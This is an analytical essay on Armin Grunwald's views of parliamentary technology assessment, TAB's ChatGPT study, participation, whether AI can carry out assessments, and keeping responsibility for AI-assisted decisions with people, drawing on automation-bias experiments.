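# Armin Grunwald on technology assessment and the governance of AI

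## Technology assessment and how it advises a parliament

Technology assessment is research that examines the possible consequences of a technology in order to inform public debate and political decisions. It began as a service to legislators. The United States Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members their own source of analysis, and several European parliaments later took up the idea. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey by EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment offices, the American example started a public debate in Germany almost at once, but the Bundestag did not pass a resolution to set up its own office until 1989. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German initials) has operated since 1990. The American office it was modeled on closed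 in 1995.

Armin Grunwald has headed TAB since 2002. After a doctorate in theoretical physics, he worked in the software industry on baggage handling for a new airport and began studying philosophy to balance the job. At thirty, he read in a local newspaper that the Bundestag had founded TAB. He had never heard of technology assessment before. His first job in the field was at the German Aerospace Center. Since October 1999 he has led the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, the largest of its kind in Germany, which runs TAB for the parliament. He has also held a chair in the philosophy and ethics of technology since 2007, and he retires in 2027. The fullest recent account of his views is a written interview, Grunwald and Frigo (2026), in *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* The interviewer, Giovanni Frigo, is more curious than hostile,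 and he works at Grunwald's institute.

### What the assessment consists of

Grunwald defines technology assessment as a set of "socio-epistemic practices" for "enhancing reflexivity" in how people shape technology and use its results. This means organising research and discussion so that decision-makers think harder before they make choices about a technology. The definition does not commit technology assessment to forecasting or to judging which technology is better.

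Grunwald thinks technology assessment needs three dimensions: anticipation, inclusion and the management of complexity. Anticipation means reasoning about possible futures to inform present decisions, without claiming to predict. Inclusion means bringing citizens, stakeholders and others affected into the assessment. Managing complexity requires deciding which consequences are relevant, because no team can study them all. A chatbot, for example, may affect schools, newsrooms, courts, wages and electricity demand. Much of the later argument about neutrality starts here, because deciding what is relevant involves a judgement about what matters.

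Technology assessment takes place in three settings: advice to policymakers, public dialogue and engineering projects. When TAB advises the Bundestag, it focuses mostly on conditions that law and public money can change, such as safety standards, research funding and incentives for innovation, rather than on the design of products.

### Technology determinism

Technology determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. If it were true, advising a parliament on its options would be pointless. The parliament would need a forecast instead, so that it could prepare in time.

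Grunwald's first argument against the belief is that people use technologies in ways their designers never imagined, so the design cannot determine the consequences. He also applies this argument to some of his allies, engineers and ethicists who hope to prevent bad effects by building good values into a product. He regards this hope as a leftover of determinism. He also draws on the sociology of technology, which he discovered in the 1990s. It describes technologies as the outcome of social choices, and it moved him from studying the consequences of technologies towards asking how people might shape technologies.

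His other argument is political. He says in Grunwald and Frigo that talk of AI "dominating" society diverts attention from the companies that build the systems and choose their purposes. He calls determinism "the ideology of the powerful" because it lets them forget their responsibility. That may well be so, but a belief can be convenient for some people and still be true. The argument from use is better, but it shows only that designers do not control outcomes and leaves open whether anyone else does.

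Grunwald partly concedes the strongest objection to his view, which is that assessment takes time, and if competition keeps shortening the innovation cycle, reflection will always come too late. He calls this prospect the ultimate victory of technology determinism, but insists he is warning of it, not predicting it. His claim that the future is open therefore depends on institutions still having time to deliberate. He also thinks the belief in technology determinism has returned in digital form, and says he sometimes feels like "an itinerant preacher" against it.

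### From request to report

The Bundestag's rules of procedure make its committee for education, research and technology assessment responsible for commissioning studies. According to its data handbook (Bundestag, 2025), the Bundestag placed TAB outside the parliamentary administration, rather than hiring its own staff, because it wanted to be close to existing expertise, keep administrative flexibility and lower the risk that parties would influence the work.

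Any committee or parliamentary group may propose a topic. According to TAB's *Working method*, the office comments on whether each proposal is scientifically feasible and what a project might aim at. A small group of rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, then discusses the proposals and chooses among them by consensus, and the full committee makes the formal decision. In an article for its twentieth anniversary, TAB (2009) wrote that members argue in these meetings, sometimes with a lot of emotion, about what level of safety is enough for radiation from mobile phone masts, or whether nuclear power belongs in the energy mix. For topics on the shortlist, TAB writes a detailed plan covering the main questions, cost, staff and time.

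Once the committee has agreed, TAB takes over. Neither the Bundestag nor the research institute may instruct TAB's head or staff about the work. Grunwald says the politicians set the agenda and the researchers elaborate it. In practice the division is a little less clear. TAB almost always commissions expert opinions on parts of a topic, which it draws together in the final report, and the rapporteurs decide on these contracts and oversee the schedule and budget. While the study runs, TAB holds workshops on interim results, where members of parliament can meet the experts and hear from interest groups.

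At the end, the rapporteurs review and comment on the report and advise the committee whether to approve it and publish it as an official parliamentary paper. The committee can then send it to the specialist committees and the plenary. Of the 144 reports that TAB produced between 1991 and 2009, 72 went into that formal procedure, and parliament had finished with 62 of them by the end of 2009. The procedure may end with a plenary vote on a recommendation, or with the lead committee simply taking note of the report. A report can therefore pass through every stage without leading to a decision, though TAB adds that members also use its studies in later debates, parliamentary questions and constituency work, which these counts don't include.

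### Options, and who chooses between them

The reports set out alternative courses of action and do not recommend one. Grunwald contrasts this with academies of science, which often tell parliaments what to do. He calls this role the "honest broker", a term he takes from the American political scientist Roger Pielke for an adviser who widens and explains the options and leaves the choice to others. He also likes to compare researchers to mapmakers and politicians to travellers, an image borrowed from work on environmental policy.

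Grunwald thinks an office can make a large difference even if it recommends nothing. Choosing a subject draws attention to it, and he says that TAB's study of a long and widespread power cut had an effect before its results came out. Adding an option changes the debate, especially where a minister or a company has claimed that there is no alternative. A report also assesses its options, for instance by how sustainable they are, so some come out better than others. He admits that this assumes arguments have some influence in politics, and that some people will find him too idealistic.

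Grunwald describes the results of a technology assessment as complex sets of if-then chains. Schematically, the researchers claim that if parliament does A, and if assumptions B hold, then C is likely to follow. They vouch for this inference but have no mandate to bring A about, since that takes a democratic decision. The conditions can also include values. For example, researchers may conclude that one option is preferable if privacy takes priority over convenience. Grunwald considers it most important to disclose these conditions, because ideology gets in through hidden premises, which critics can't examine.

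The scheme is attractive, and it explains how an adviser can reason about values without dictating them. But parliament can choose only some of the conditions. It can pass a law on data protection in schools, for example, but it cannot choose how fast a company in California releases its next model. A report that lists an assumption of that kind next to a policy measure has to make clear which one parliament can decide.

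### Ten weeks on ChatGPT

TAB's study of ChatGPT shows the procedure at its fastest. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. According to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023), the research committee asked the office on 10 February 2023 to examine the technical, social and ethical effects of such systems, with special attention to education. TAB had a head start because it was already working on a project about AI in schools and universities. The committee published the study on 21 April, ten weeks after requesting it. During those ten weeks, OpenAI released a successor model, GPT-4.

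That was very quick compared with TAB's early full projects. TAB studies have no standard length, because the committee agrees time and money with the head of the office case by case, but the Bundestag's publication list gives an idea of the early pace. The plan for a study of groundwater protection came out in April 1991 and the final report in December 1993, 32 months later. A study of a proposed space transport system took 18 months from preliminary study to report, and one on environmental goals in European technical standards took 27 months just from interim to final report. At that pace, a study of ChatGPT that began in February 2023 would have appeared between the summer of 2024 and the end of 2025. TAB now offers shorter studies with smaller reports for urgent requests.

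In *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* ("ChatGPT and other computer models for language processing", 2023), Steffen Albrecht explains how the models work and then goes through scenarios of use: an assistant in office software, a chatbot for people with mental health problems, automated journalism, search by chatbot and enquiries to public authorities. He holds that one can weigh opportunities against risks only for a specific application. Several of his findings have the conditional form that Grunwald describes. For example, schools can use the system only if they can make sure that no personal data reaches it. More generally, because the fluent language makes errors hard to spot, responsible use is possible only where users can judge the quality of the answers or where factual accuracy matters less.

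The paper is thinner on options. Albrecht says that because the technology is moving so fast, he aims less to propose concrete courses of action than to raise questions for further observation. His last chapter does mention that parliament or government could look for gaps that existing law can close until the European Union finishes its AI Act, write guidelines for public authorities, encourage developers to be more open through non-binding rules, or fund research on bias and on better tests. But he does not develop these into alternative packages with their costs and consequences, which the mapmaker image would lead one to expect.

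The committee used the study as the basis for a debate. TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023) announced a public session with invited experts for 26 April, five days after publication, with a live broadcast. The announcement does not tie the study to any bill or motion. A well-informed hearing is a fair result for a paper meant to supply questions, and members got one while the subject was still new to them. It is much harder to say whether the study changed any later decision.

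### Whether such advice can be neutral

In his chapter on regulation, Albrecht writes that language models affect the foundations of human knowledge and life together, and that it therefore seems appropriate for the state to set the conditions for developing and using them. He sees more transparency, recognisable labels on machine-made text and protection of users' data as especially urgent. Many people would agree with this cautiously worded view, but Albrecht is no longer presenting alternatives neutrally. A member of parliament who feared that early rules would drive developers abroad would find a view that competes with their own, with no explanation of what one has to value in order to share it.

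In 1975 the British sociologist Brian Wynne published a critique that Grunwald cites as the classic accusation that technology assessment is technocratic, meaning that experts settle political matters and present the result as analysis. Other scholars of science and society have added that an office funded by parliament that also wants parliament to listen is part of the system it would have to criticise.

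Grunwald conceded much of this in a 1999 article, which Frigo quotes to him in the interview. He noted that TAB's statutes oblige it to abstain from prescriptive recommendations and evaluations, but added that nobody can strictly separate description from prescription in practice. Even the choice of terms carries values. Whether a report calls a chatbot in the classroom a tutor or a text generator will affect how readers understand the rest of it. By 2026 he goes further and reports a wide consensus that technology assessment inevitably deals with values and should do so openly. TAB also promises to disclose and justify its value judgements, which its statutes ruled out in 1999.

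Grunwald therefore defends a limited neutrality rather than freedom from values. The office serves no party and makes no decisions, but it is committed to democracy. He gives the example of a dictator who orders a study of surveillance technology to make sure that opponents cannot hack it. Even if the study's methods were flawless, Grunwald would not call it technology assessment, because its purpose cannot be justified and the people affected have no part in it. If a movement sets out to strip minorities of civil rights or abolish inclusive democracy, he says, technology assessment cannot stay neutral without contradicting itself.

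This answers the charge of partisanship fairly well, but it does less to address Wynne's worry, which was not about parties. Researchers can disclose the values they have noticed, but they can easily miss a premise that everyone involved shares. They also cannot make every choice of which conditions to study depend on a further condition, since the list has to start somewhere. Grunwald relies on outside critics, including other disciplines, organised interests and ordinary citizens, to test a report and expose its assumptions. This is a sensible safeguard, but its effectiveness depends on how wide a range of critics get a hearing.

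Grunwald acknowledges that an office might censor itself in favour of the existing order because it fears resistance and the loss of funds, which it could face if, for example, it attacked the goal of unlimited economic growth. He considers such dangers serious but "not lethal as history has proven". The American office was closed, however, and Grunwald, who compares its closure to an earthquake, left the field for some months.

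### What the consensus rule protects

Germany responds to these pressures by requiring all parliamentary groups to agree on the choice of topics. According to Grunwald and Frigo, the groups must also reach consensus to commission a project and to approve its results. Grunwald believes that this is why TAB delivers neither socialist nor conservative reports. His explanation makes sense, because under majority rule the governing parties could order studies that suit them and shelve the rest, and the opposition would soon treat every TAB report as government material. Consensus gives each side a reason to trust the reports. It probably also helps the office to last, since no party has cause to see it as the instrument of another.

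The same rule gives every group a veto, regardless of size. The record does not suggest that this keeps controversial topics off the agenda. TAB has reported on genetic engineering, biometric identification, the health effects of mobile phone networks and new weapons technology, all of which divided the parties. TAB did say that many requests fail, but it attributed this to growing demand, so the refusals are not evidence of vetoes. A list of rejected proposals, with reasons, would be much better evidence of whether the veto narrows the agenda.

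The need for consensus is more likely to narrow how a topic is studied than to keep it off the agenda. Rapporteurs who disagree about nuclear power can still agree to study it if the questions leave room for each of their positions, and according to the 2009 account, they argue over a project's aims and methods as well as its subject. Those writing the report know from the start that every parliamentary group will have to accept the final text, which can soften their wording even without an instruction. The rule protects TAB well against capture by one party but not against assumptions that all the parties share, which is where Grunwald sees the risk of self-censorship. Allowing a minority of members to commission a study on their own would open the agenda further, but each report would then be identified with its sponsor.

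The rule also works badly when a parliamentary group opposes inclusive democracy, because every group has a seat among the rapporteurs. Grunwald wants technology assessment to take a stand against movements that would exclude people from civil rights. He does not explain how TAB could do so against a group in the Bundestag when it needs that group's consent to carry out a study and to release it.

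## Assessing AI early and with the people affected

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the control dilemma, the best-known problem in technology assessment. While a technology is new, developers and governments can still change it easily, but nobody knows much about its effects. Once the effects are clear, people have spent money on the technology and built their routines around it, so it is too hard to change.

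Grunwald thinks people exaggerate the dilemma. In Grunwald and Frigo he calls the strict division between early and late "a theoretically constructed artifact". He says assessors always work somewhere in between, with some knowledge and some room for change, and should choose methods that fit what people know at the time. He adds that the dilemma would make technology assessment impossible, yet it works in practice.

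That last argument is weak because Collingridge's problem is about control, and an office could publish a sound report at every stage without reaching anyone who could still change the technology. Whether Grunwald has an answer depends on what his staged approach can deliver while the technology is still easy to change.

### Three stages, applied to care robots

Grunwald developed his ideas about the first stage during the debate on nanotechnology. Twenty to twenty-five years ago, members of parliament in Britain and Germany wanted guidance on it, but almost nothing was known about its possible effects. An environmental impact assessment was impossible because it needs data solid enough to stand up in court. But researchers could study the debate itself, in which some enthusiasts promised something close to paradise. From about 2005 Grunwald wrote about how to examine such visions, and some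 ten years later he broadened the method into hermeneutic technology assessment, the study of what people take a new technology to mean. He credits the early work with preparing the ground for the ordinary impact assessments that nano products go through today. He may be right, but regulators might well have introduced those assessments anyway once they had products and data.

Care robots also became a subject of public debate very early. A manufacturer may present such a robot as a companion, while a nurse sees a lifting device and a finance ministry sees a solution to staff shortages, because each has a different idea of what care is. When TAB studied care robotics for the Bundestag, its researchers ended up asking what society understands by good care, which they could not settle with efficiency figures. Grunwald argues that the more speculative the consequences, the less a study of them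 can guide a concrete decision. A hermeneutic study would therefore be a poor basis for banning or subsidising care robots, but it can give the later debate clearer terms and show which values are at stake.

In the middle stage, possible uses become clearer and assessors can write scenarios. In one, care homes might buy robots to lift patients, with insurers paying for each lift. In another, robots might keep people with dementia company at night. The first raises questions about injuries, liability and training, and the second about deception and loneliness. A parliament can compare the two and ask what rules or funding would make either acceptable.

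Later still, engineers are choosing between specific designs, and assessors can work with them and with future users. They might ask whether a resident can switch off the camera, or when the robot has to call a human being. The work continues after the sale. A home might respond to a reliable robot by cutting the night shift, which the engineers never intended and which only monitoring would reveal. (Legal duties to monitor AI systems come up later, with the EU AI Act.)

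The scheme works well for a machine that moves through the stages as a unit, but it fits AI less neatly. A care robot might be in the last stage while its supplier replaces its language model every few months, and each new model starts again at the first stage. The assessors may have settled where the robot's camera goes without knowing what the next model will say to a frightened resident.

### Whether assessment can keep up

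All of this takes time, and Grunwald accepts that acceleration could make it fail. Suppose people know enough to choose between options at date K, change becomes too expensive at date L, and an assessment takes a period D. If assessors begin only at K, they can influence the technology only if K + D falls before L. Starting earlier, with studies of meaning, helps because part of the work is finished before K. But if competition brings L forward and D stays the same, the time left to influence the technology shrinks and eventually disappears.

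AI is the hardest case so far because it is improving so quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluator METR that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. If the trend held, time horizons would grow about tenfold during a one-year study and about a hundredfold during a two-year one. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, or a little over three working days. On the same trend, a committee that ordered a one-year study today would receive it when the figure was about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Even in the ten weeks that TAB needed for its ChatGPT study, time horizons would grow by more than half.

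This doesn't make a report ten times out of date, because METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and findings age at different rates. Albrecht's condition that schools must keep personal data away from the system applies however capable the model is. His warning that users may miss errors needs to be rechecked with each generation of models, and a scenario about which jobs a system can do may be out of date before the committee reads it. It would help if assessors marked the findings that depend on current capabilities, so that a short update could replace only those.

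Another, more general reply to the speed objection comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society, but think the pace will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast capabilities improve. Like Grunwald, they reject a view they call determinism. In their case, it is the view that superintelligence will remove every such bottleneck, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that in some domains the use of AI lags decades behind innovation.

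They are probably right about care robots. A care home has to find the money, train its staff, settle who is liable and win over the residents, so a two-year study could easily be finished in time. Chatbots spread differently, because pupils could use ChatGPT at home as soon as OpenAI released it, without waiting for a school to decide anything. Slow organisations also both help and hinder Grunwald, because parliament is one of them. If a ministry takes three years to change its rules, it gains little from hospitals being slow as well.

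The speed objection is therefore strongest for software that reaches users directly, at least while each assessment is a separate project with a request, a plan and a final report. Grunwald proposes assessing technology throughout research and development and monitoring it after release, which suits such software better than a single large study. This would need permanent staff, regular short reports and a committee willing to read them.

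### From scepticism to inclusion

Grunwald did not always think that an assessment had to include the people affected. When he entered the field in 1991, he worked with ethicists who more or less rejected participation, though he says he was never that strict himself. In a passage from 2000, quoted in *Up the Participation Ladder* (2022), he argues against steering technology by public acceptance, because policymakers can only achieve acceptance in the present and it may change quickly, for instance after an accident. People also tend to prefer short-term advantages to long-term obligations, so policymakers who followed acceptance alone would struggle to pursue long-term goals.

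He also doubted whether participation makes decisions more legitimate. His list of *Publications* (2024) includes a 2004 article on that question, subtitled "A sceptical analysis". A few years earlier he had argued that moving from representative to participatory procedures shifts the problem of legitimacy without automatically solving it. A citizens' forum, for example, may have a few dozen members. Everyone else is outside, as they would be outside a meeting of experts, and they did not choose the members and cannot vote them out.

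By 2018 he was asking whether technology assessment is connected with democracy necessarily or only by accident. Grunwald (2018), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung und Demokratie* ("Technology assessment and democracy"), points out that the main purpose of the American office was to restore the separation of powers, which is a reason to advise a legislature but not to involve citizens. Grunwald (2019), in *The inherently democratic nature of technology assessment*, concedes that history alone cannot establish an inherent connection, and draws on the philosophers John Dewey and Jürgen Habermas to argue for one.

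Grunwald takes from Dewey the idea that democracy exists to regulate the indirect consequences of what people do, and that everyone counts as capable of helping to decide how. Many of the consequences that assessors study are indirect. When a manufacturer and a care home sign a contract for robots, for example, the residents and night staff live with the results even though they weren't party to it. From Habermas he takes discourse ethics, according to which moral norms must be justified in a fair exchange of reasons among the people they concern. Ethicists can't conduct that exchange on everyone else's behalf. Grunwald concludes that inclusion is part of what makes a study a technology assessment.

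Grunwald has changed his mind less than the titles suggest. The 2004 article is about whether participation makes a decision legitimate, whereas the later work is about what an assessment needs to count as one. It is consistent to think that researchers must listen to residents before assessing care robots and that the residents' view doesn't settle what parliament should do. Grunwald seems to think both. He says in the interview that decentralised reflection on values can complement democratic decision-making but not replace it, and he lists how participatory results relate to formally legitimate procedures as an open question.

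Two citizens' juries that the British data protection regulator helped to organise are a good example of what a forum can add. Each jury had 18 people, recruited to reflect the wider population, and met for five days. Jurors considered how much accuracy an AI system should give up to be easier to explain. They compared three systems in four situations, two in healthcare, one in recruitment and one in criminal justice. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that jurors preferred accuracy in the medical cases but valued explanations at least as highly in the other two. The regulator had already drawn on the results for its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute.

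The juries gave regulators evidence that people do not always want an explanation, and so a reason to treat a hospital differently from an employer. They did not give hospitals permission to use systems that nobody can explain. Thirty-six people cannot consent for patients who have never heard of them, and the organisers had already assumed, in the question they set, that some AI system would be in use. If recruitment, information and time are fair, participation can make assessors' criteria more legitimate and reveal consequences that the experts missed, but the authority to act on the result has to come from a body that the public can remove.

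Fairness is also harder to achieve than the theory implies. In *TA and democratic theories*, Delvenne and Parotte note that the field usually treats its commitment to rational argument as uncontroversial, and they look for points of friction between deliberative democracy and other theories of democracy. One is probably that a forum built on argument favours people who are used to arguing in public and can spare the time. A night nurse with a second job may know more than anyone about what happens in a care home at night, but she is unlikely to give up five days. Such people often have more influence through unions, patient associations and consumer groups, which press their case uninvited, so an assessor who counts only the invited participants will miss them.

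### Whether AI could do the assessing

Frigo asks Grunwald whether AI systems could carry out technology assessments (TA) themselves. Grunwald grants that a chatbot will give a passable answer about the consequences of gene editing, yet he concludes that "AI can only simulate TA but not do TA". He supports this with one argument for each dimension of technology assessment and another about transparency.

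On anticipation, Grunwald says that AI calculates from past data and so can only extend old patterns, while people can also think without such data or against them. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026, when AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, in some cases with entirely new constructions. Part of the explanation is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and learns from those that score well, so that it learns from its own successes as well as from what people wrote earlier. Grunwald also points out elsewhere in the interview that human assessors have no data from the future either.

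His case would be stronger if he argued that technology assessments are hard to check. Software can check a proof at once, but nobody can check this year whether care robots will make residents lonelier in 2035. METR has tested models on some work that is also hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to technology assessment than a proof is. The results are a good reason not to hand a study over to a model in December 2026, but they don't show that models will always fall short.

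Grunwald's argument about relevance has aged similarly. He says that AI judges relevance mainly by frequency in the data, while a search for early warnings has to look for weak signals. A user can now tell a system to search for rare and odd cases, but picking out the ones that matter still takes judgement. His complaint that AI systems are black boxes is stronger. Anyone can check an if-then chain without knowing who produced it, but a reader may also want to know why the assessor left some consequence out. A researcher can explain and defend that choice when questioned. A model will also produce an explanation, but the reader can't be sure that it describes how the model made the selection.

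The argument from inclusion doesn't depend on how capable the models are. An AI system can write a discussion between a nurse, a resident and the resident's daughter, but no real nurse, resident or daughter has taken part. Grunwald takes from Dewey and Habermas the view that people have a claim to help regulate what affects them, so inclusion is more than a way to gather information. Even a simulation that predicted every word these people would have said wouldn't satisfy that claim, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election. It would also give them no chance to object to the question they were supposedly answering.

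However, this rules out less than Grunwald suggests. An AI system could interview two thousand real care workers, in their own languages and at the end of their shifts, and sort their answers for the researchers. This would consult real people, perhaps including night nurses who could never attend a forum. The workers would not have deliberated with one another, so the interviews could not replace a jury, but they would be much better than a simulation.

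Grunwald welcomes AI as a tool, and two colleagues at his institute have considered how researchers might use it. In *Generative KI für TA* ("Generative AI for technology assessment"), Eppler and Heil (2025) take the example of horizon scanning, the search for early signs of new developments, which TAB also carries out. They think generative AI can help researchers group the material they have collected and can suggest ideas. They think it is most useful for presentation, such as turning notes into prose, making slides and helping with translation. It can make a literature review easier to write, but researchers must not hand the whole task over to it, since the tools may overlook relevant sources and invent others. Researchers have to check everything it produces before they use it.

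Eppler and Heil wrote about the models of 2024 and 2025, and some of their reasons are out of date. For example, they rate AI reasoning as rather poor and mention a model that failed an altered river-crossing puzzle, probably because it applied the solution to the familiar version. Their rule about checking has lasted better, but it limits how much time the tools can save. A researcher who has to read all the sources to confirm a summary mainly saves the time it takes to write one. Eppler and Heil might not mind, because they think people come to understand a subject partly through close reading, summarising and writing, and they worry that time pressure and convenience will cause assessors to lose these skills.

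AI can therefore shorten only part of D, the time an assessment takes. Searching and drafting in a one-year study could go much faster, but a citizens' jury would still need its five days, and the parliamentary groups would still have to agree on the report.

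## Keeping responsibility for AI decisions with people

Grunwald's view that AI can only simulate an assessment is part of his broader position on who can make decisions at all. When Frigo asks him what it means to be a human thinker in a world "dominated by AI", Grunwald answers that it depends on what people take a robot to be. They can see it as a means to an end, like a wheelchair or a washing machine, or as a new neighbour that grows more human every year and has none of our weaknesses. He thinks people already talk about robots in the second way, since they say that robots decide, learn and show emotions.

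### Whether AI can dominate anyone

Grunwald regards a robot as a means to an end. In Grunwald and Frigo he argues that AI consists of algorithms, software and huge data sets, and that its strength is statistics. It calculates but has no will or intentions, so it cannot dominate anyone. If people feel dominated, they have stopped thinking for themselves, trusted the system's results and let it make their decisions. Grunwald concludes that people are guilty of failing to shape AI, not victims of it. For the same reason, he complains that talk of AI's dominance hides the companies behind the systems.

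Grunwald usefully corrects the way people talk about computers. A bank clerk may say that the computer has refused a loan, but people at the bank bought the software, chose the cut-off score and decided whether the clerk could overrule it. An applicant who knows this can ask to speak to those people. But Grunwald's "we" is too broad. It puts part of the blame on the applicant, who has not passed any decision to a machine and may have had no other bank to go to.

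Grunwald also moves too quickly from the claim that AI only calculates to the conclusion that it has no intentions. Nerve cells only pass on electrical and chemical signals, yet people have intentions. A description of the parts does not show what the whole can do, so Grunwald needs a reason why calculation in particular can never produce intentions.

Grunwald's answer to the French sociologist Bruno Latour has a similar weakness. Latour counted objects among the actors in social life, such as the speed bump, which slows drivers down much as a police officer would. Grunwald finds the idea useful for breaking up habits of thought, but says that "as soon as things get serious humans are needed". A speed bump or a river can't take part in a hearing. People can only speak on its behalf, so people still give reasons, weigh arguments, decide and take responsibility.

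Grunwald's argument works for rivers, but a chatbot can, in a limited sense, take part in a hearing by stating a case and responding to objections. He therefore cannot exclude it on the ground that it has nothing to say. He would have to argue that its sentences are not reasons it holds, which leads back to the question about intentions. Latour also made a more modest point, that objects change what people do whether or not anyone consults them, and Grunwald's answer does not refute it.

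### The Ethics Council on human authorship

The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) makes a fuller case for reserving decisions to people. It responds to a request from the president of the Bundestag, who asked the council in October 2020 to examine the ethics of relations between humans and machines. According to DRZE's *German Ethics Council*, the law gives the council twenty-six members from fields such as medicine, theology, philosophy, economics and law, so that it covers a range of opinion. Grunwald was a member of the council and of the working group that drafted the report, but the report states the council's collective position, which is more guarded than his own in some places and stricter in others.

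The Council counts something as an action only if it is purposive, intentional and controlled. It calls people's ability to bring about events in this way "authorship". It holds that human reason depends on having a body and belonging to a society, and that moral judgement draws on abilities that work only together, including empathy, weighing conflicting values and justifying what one does. It concludes that software does not act and cannot bear moral or legal responsibility.

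The Council shows more clearly than Grunwald where this reasoning could fail. It presents the claim that machines have no purposes as an assumption. It also grants that a machine able to change its surroundings in an active, purposeful and controlled way could bear responsibility and would have to count as a person, though it considers treating machines this way inappropriate now and for the foreseeable future. It recommends a narrow use of the word "action" partly because machines imitate people so well, which is a good reason for careful language but little evidence of what machines are.

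The argument from the body explains why AI might reason differently from a person, but it does not show that only embodied reason can have purposes. The capacity to feel may be a firmer basis for keeping responsibility with people. If a system cannot suffer or care about anything, it has nothing at stake when someone blames it, and punishing it would achieve nothing. But this would leave open whether AI systems could be responsible if they ever came to have feelings, and nobody has a reliable test for whether they do.

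The Council's account of responsibility as a relation with five parts is more useful in practice: who is responsible, to whom, before what authority, for what, and under what norm. A caseworker who stops a benefit, for example, is responsible to the claimant, before an administrative court, for that decision, under social law. If software replaces the caseworker, the other four parts remain, but the responsible person is missing. The Council holds the people behind the system responsible in their various roles, but admits that it is often difficult to say how much responsibility each bears.

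The Council's main test for any use of AI is whether handing over a task extends or diminishes human authorship, and for whom. Software that finds tumours earlier gives patients more treatment options and doctors more time to talk to them, but doctors who rely on it may lose the ability to find tumours themselves. The Council rules out replacing people completely only where the purpose of the work requires people to meet in person, and otherwise wants each case judged separately. The test provides no way to weigh a patient's gain against a doctor's loss, so two people could apply it carefully and still disagree.

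### Giving reasons for agreeing with the machine

The Council applies the test in its recommendations for public administration. It mentions AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts a jobseeker's prospects of returning to work. Critics objected that the system put the goals of a restrictive budget policy ahead of each person's need for help.

Suppose that a similar system gives a 52-year-old bookkeeper a low score, and that the job centre reserves its expensive courses for people with higher scores. Her caseworker has the final say and thinks she would do well on a course. The rules may let him accept the score with one click but require a half-page justification to depart from it. If she then drops out of the course, he will also have to explain why he overruled the system. Although the decision is formally his, he has strong reasons to follow the score.

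The Council proposes that authorities examine whether to reverse this duty, so that officials must justify following the recommendation rather than departing from it. The caseworker would then have to write down why a low score fits this particular bookkeeper. That would make him look at her file, which would restore some of his authorship of the decision. It would also help her, because the Council wants those affected to be able to inspect and challenge decisions, and a written reason is much easier to challenge than a number.

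The proposal has obvious drawbacks. An official with forty files will soon reuse the same sentence whenever he agrees with the score. Worse, if departing from the score needs no explanation, he can reject an applicant with a good score out of prejudice without giving a reason. It would probably be better to ask for brief reasons either way, and to have officials record their own view before they see the score.

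Grunwald's own comments at the time were more emphatic than the Council's, but also more permissive. In *KIT expert* (2023), a statement from his university, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, he insists that people must continue to have the last word and that machines must not decide people's fates by their manufacturers' rules without expert human control. Yet he also says that even delegating a decision entirely to an AI system can serve human autonomy. The Council, by contrast, wants a person at the end of any technical process who has the power to decide and is able and obliged to take responsibility.

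### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Letting people make the final decision achieves little if they only ever agree with the machine. Grunwald is particularly concerned about automation bias, which he describes as a tendency to believe automated advice more than human considerations. This description combines two claims, that people follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and that they trust it more than they would trust a person's. Experiments support the first claim much better than the second.

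For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists each classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

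The radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than usual. But after the first ten scans, almost one in three came with a wrong suggestion. A good system makes far fewer mistakes, so reviewers have less reason to stay alert.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examined the other claim in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also from 2023. In three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, they compared how readily people followed equivalent predictions from an algorithm and a human expert. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm, even in the largest experiment, which tested civil servants. In the experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern,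 perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had made them more cautious.

So people may defer to advice in general and not to machines in particular, but that does little to protect the bookkeeper. A hundred human experts would make different mistakes, whereas one system can repeat the same mistake in every job centre in the country, and officials who defer to it will pass the mistake on.

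In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. As systems improve, therefore, human review will more often reduce accuracy, and anyone who wants people to have the last word will have to argue that having someone who can answer for a decision is worth some additional errors.

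Their argument is good when an authority is deciding whether to take a child from its parents, because the parents are owed reasons from somebody who can be questioned. It is much weaker for reading scans, where most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate result. The Council partly accepts this, saying that hospitals must offer patients an AI application if careful studies have shown it to be better than conventional treatment.

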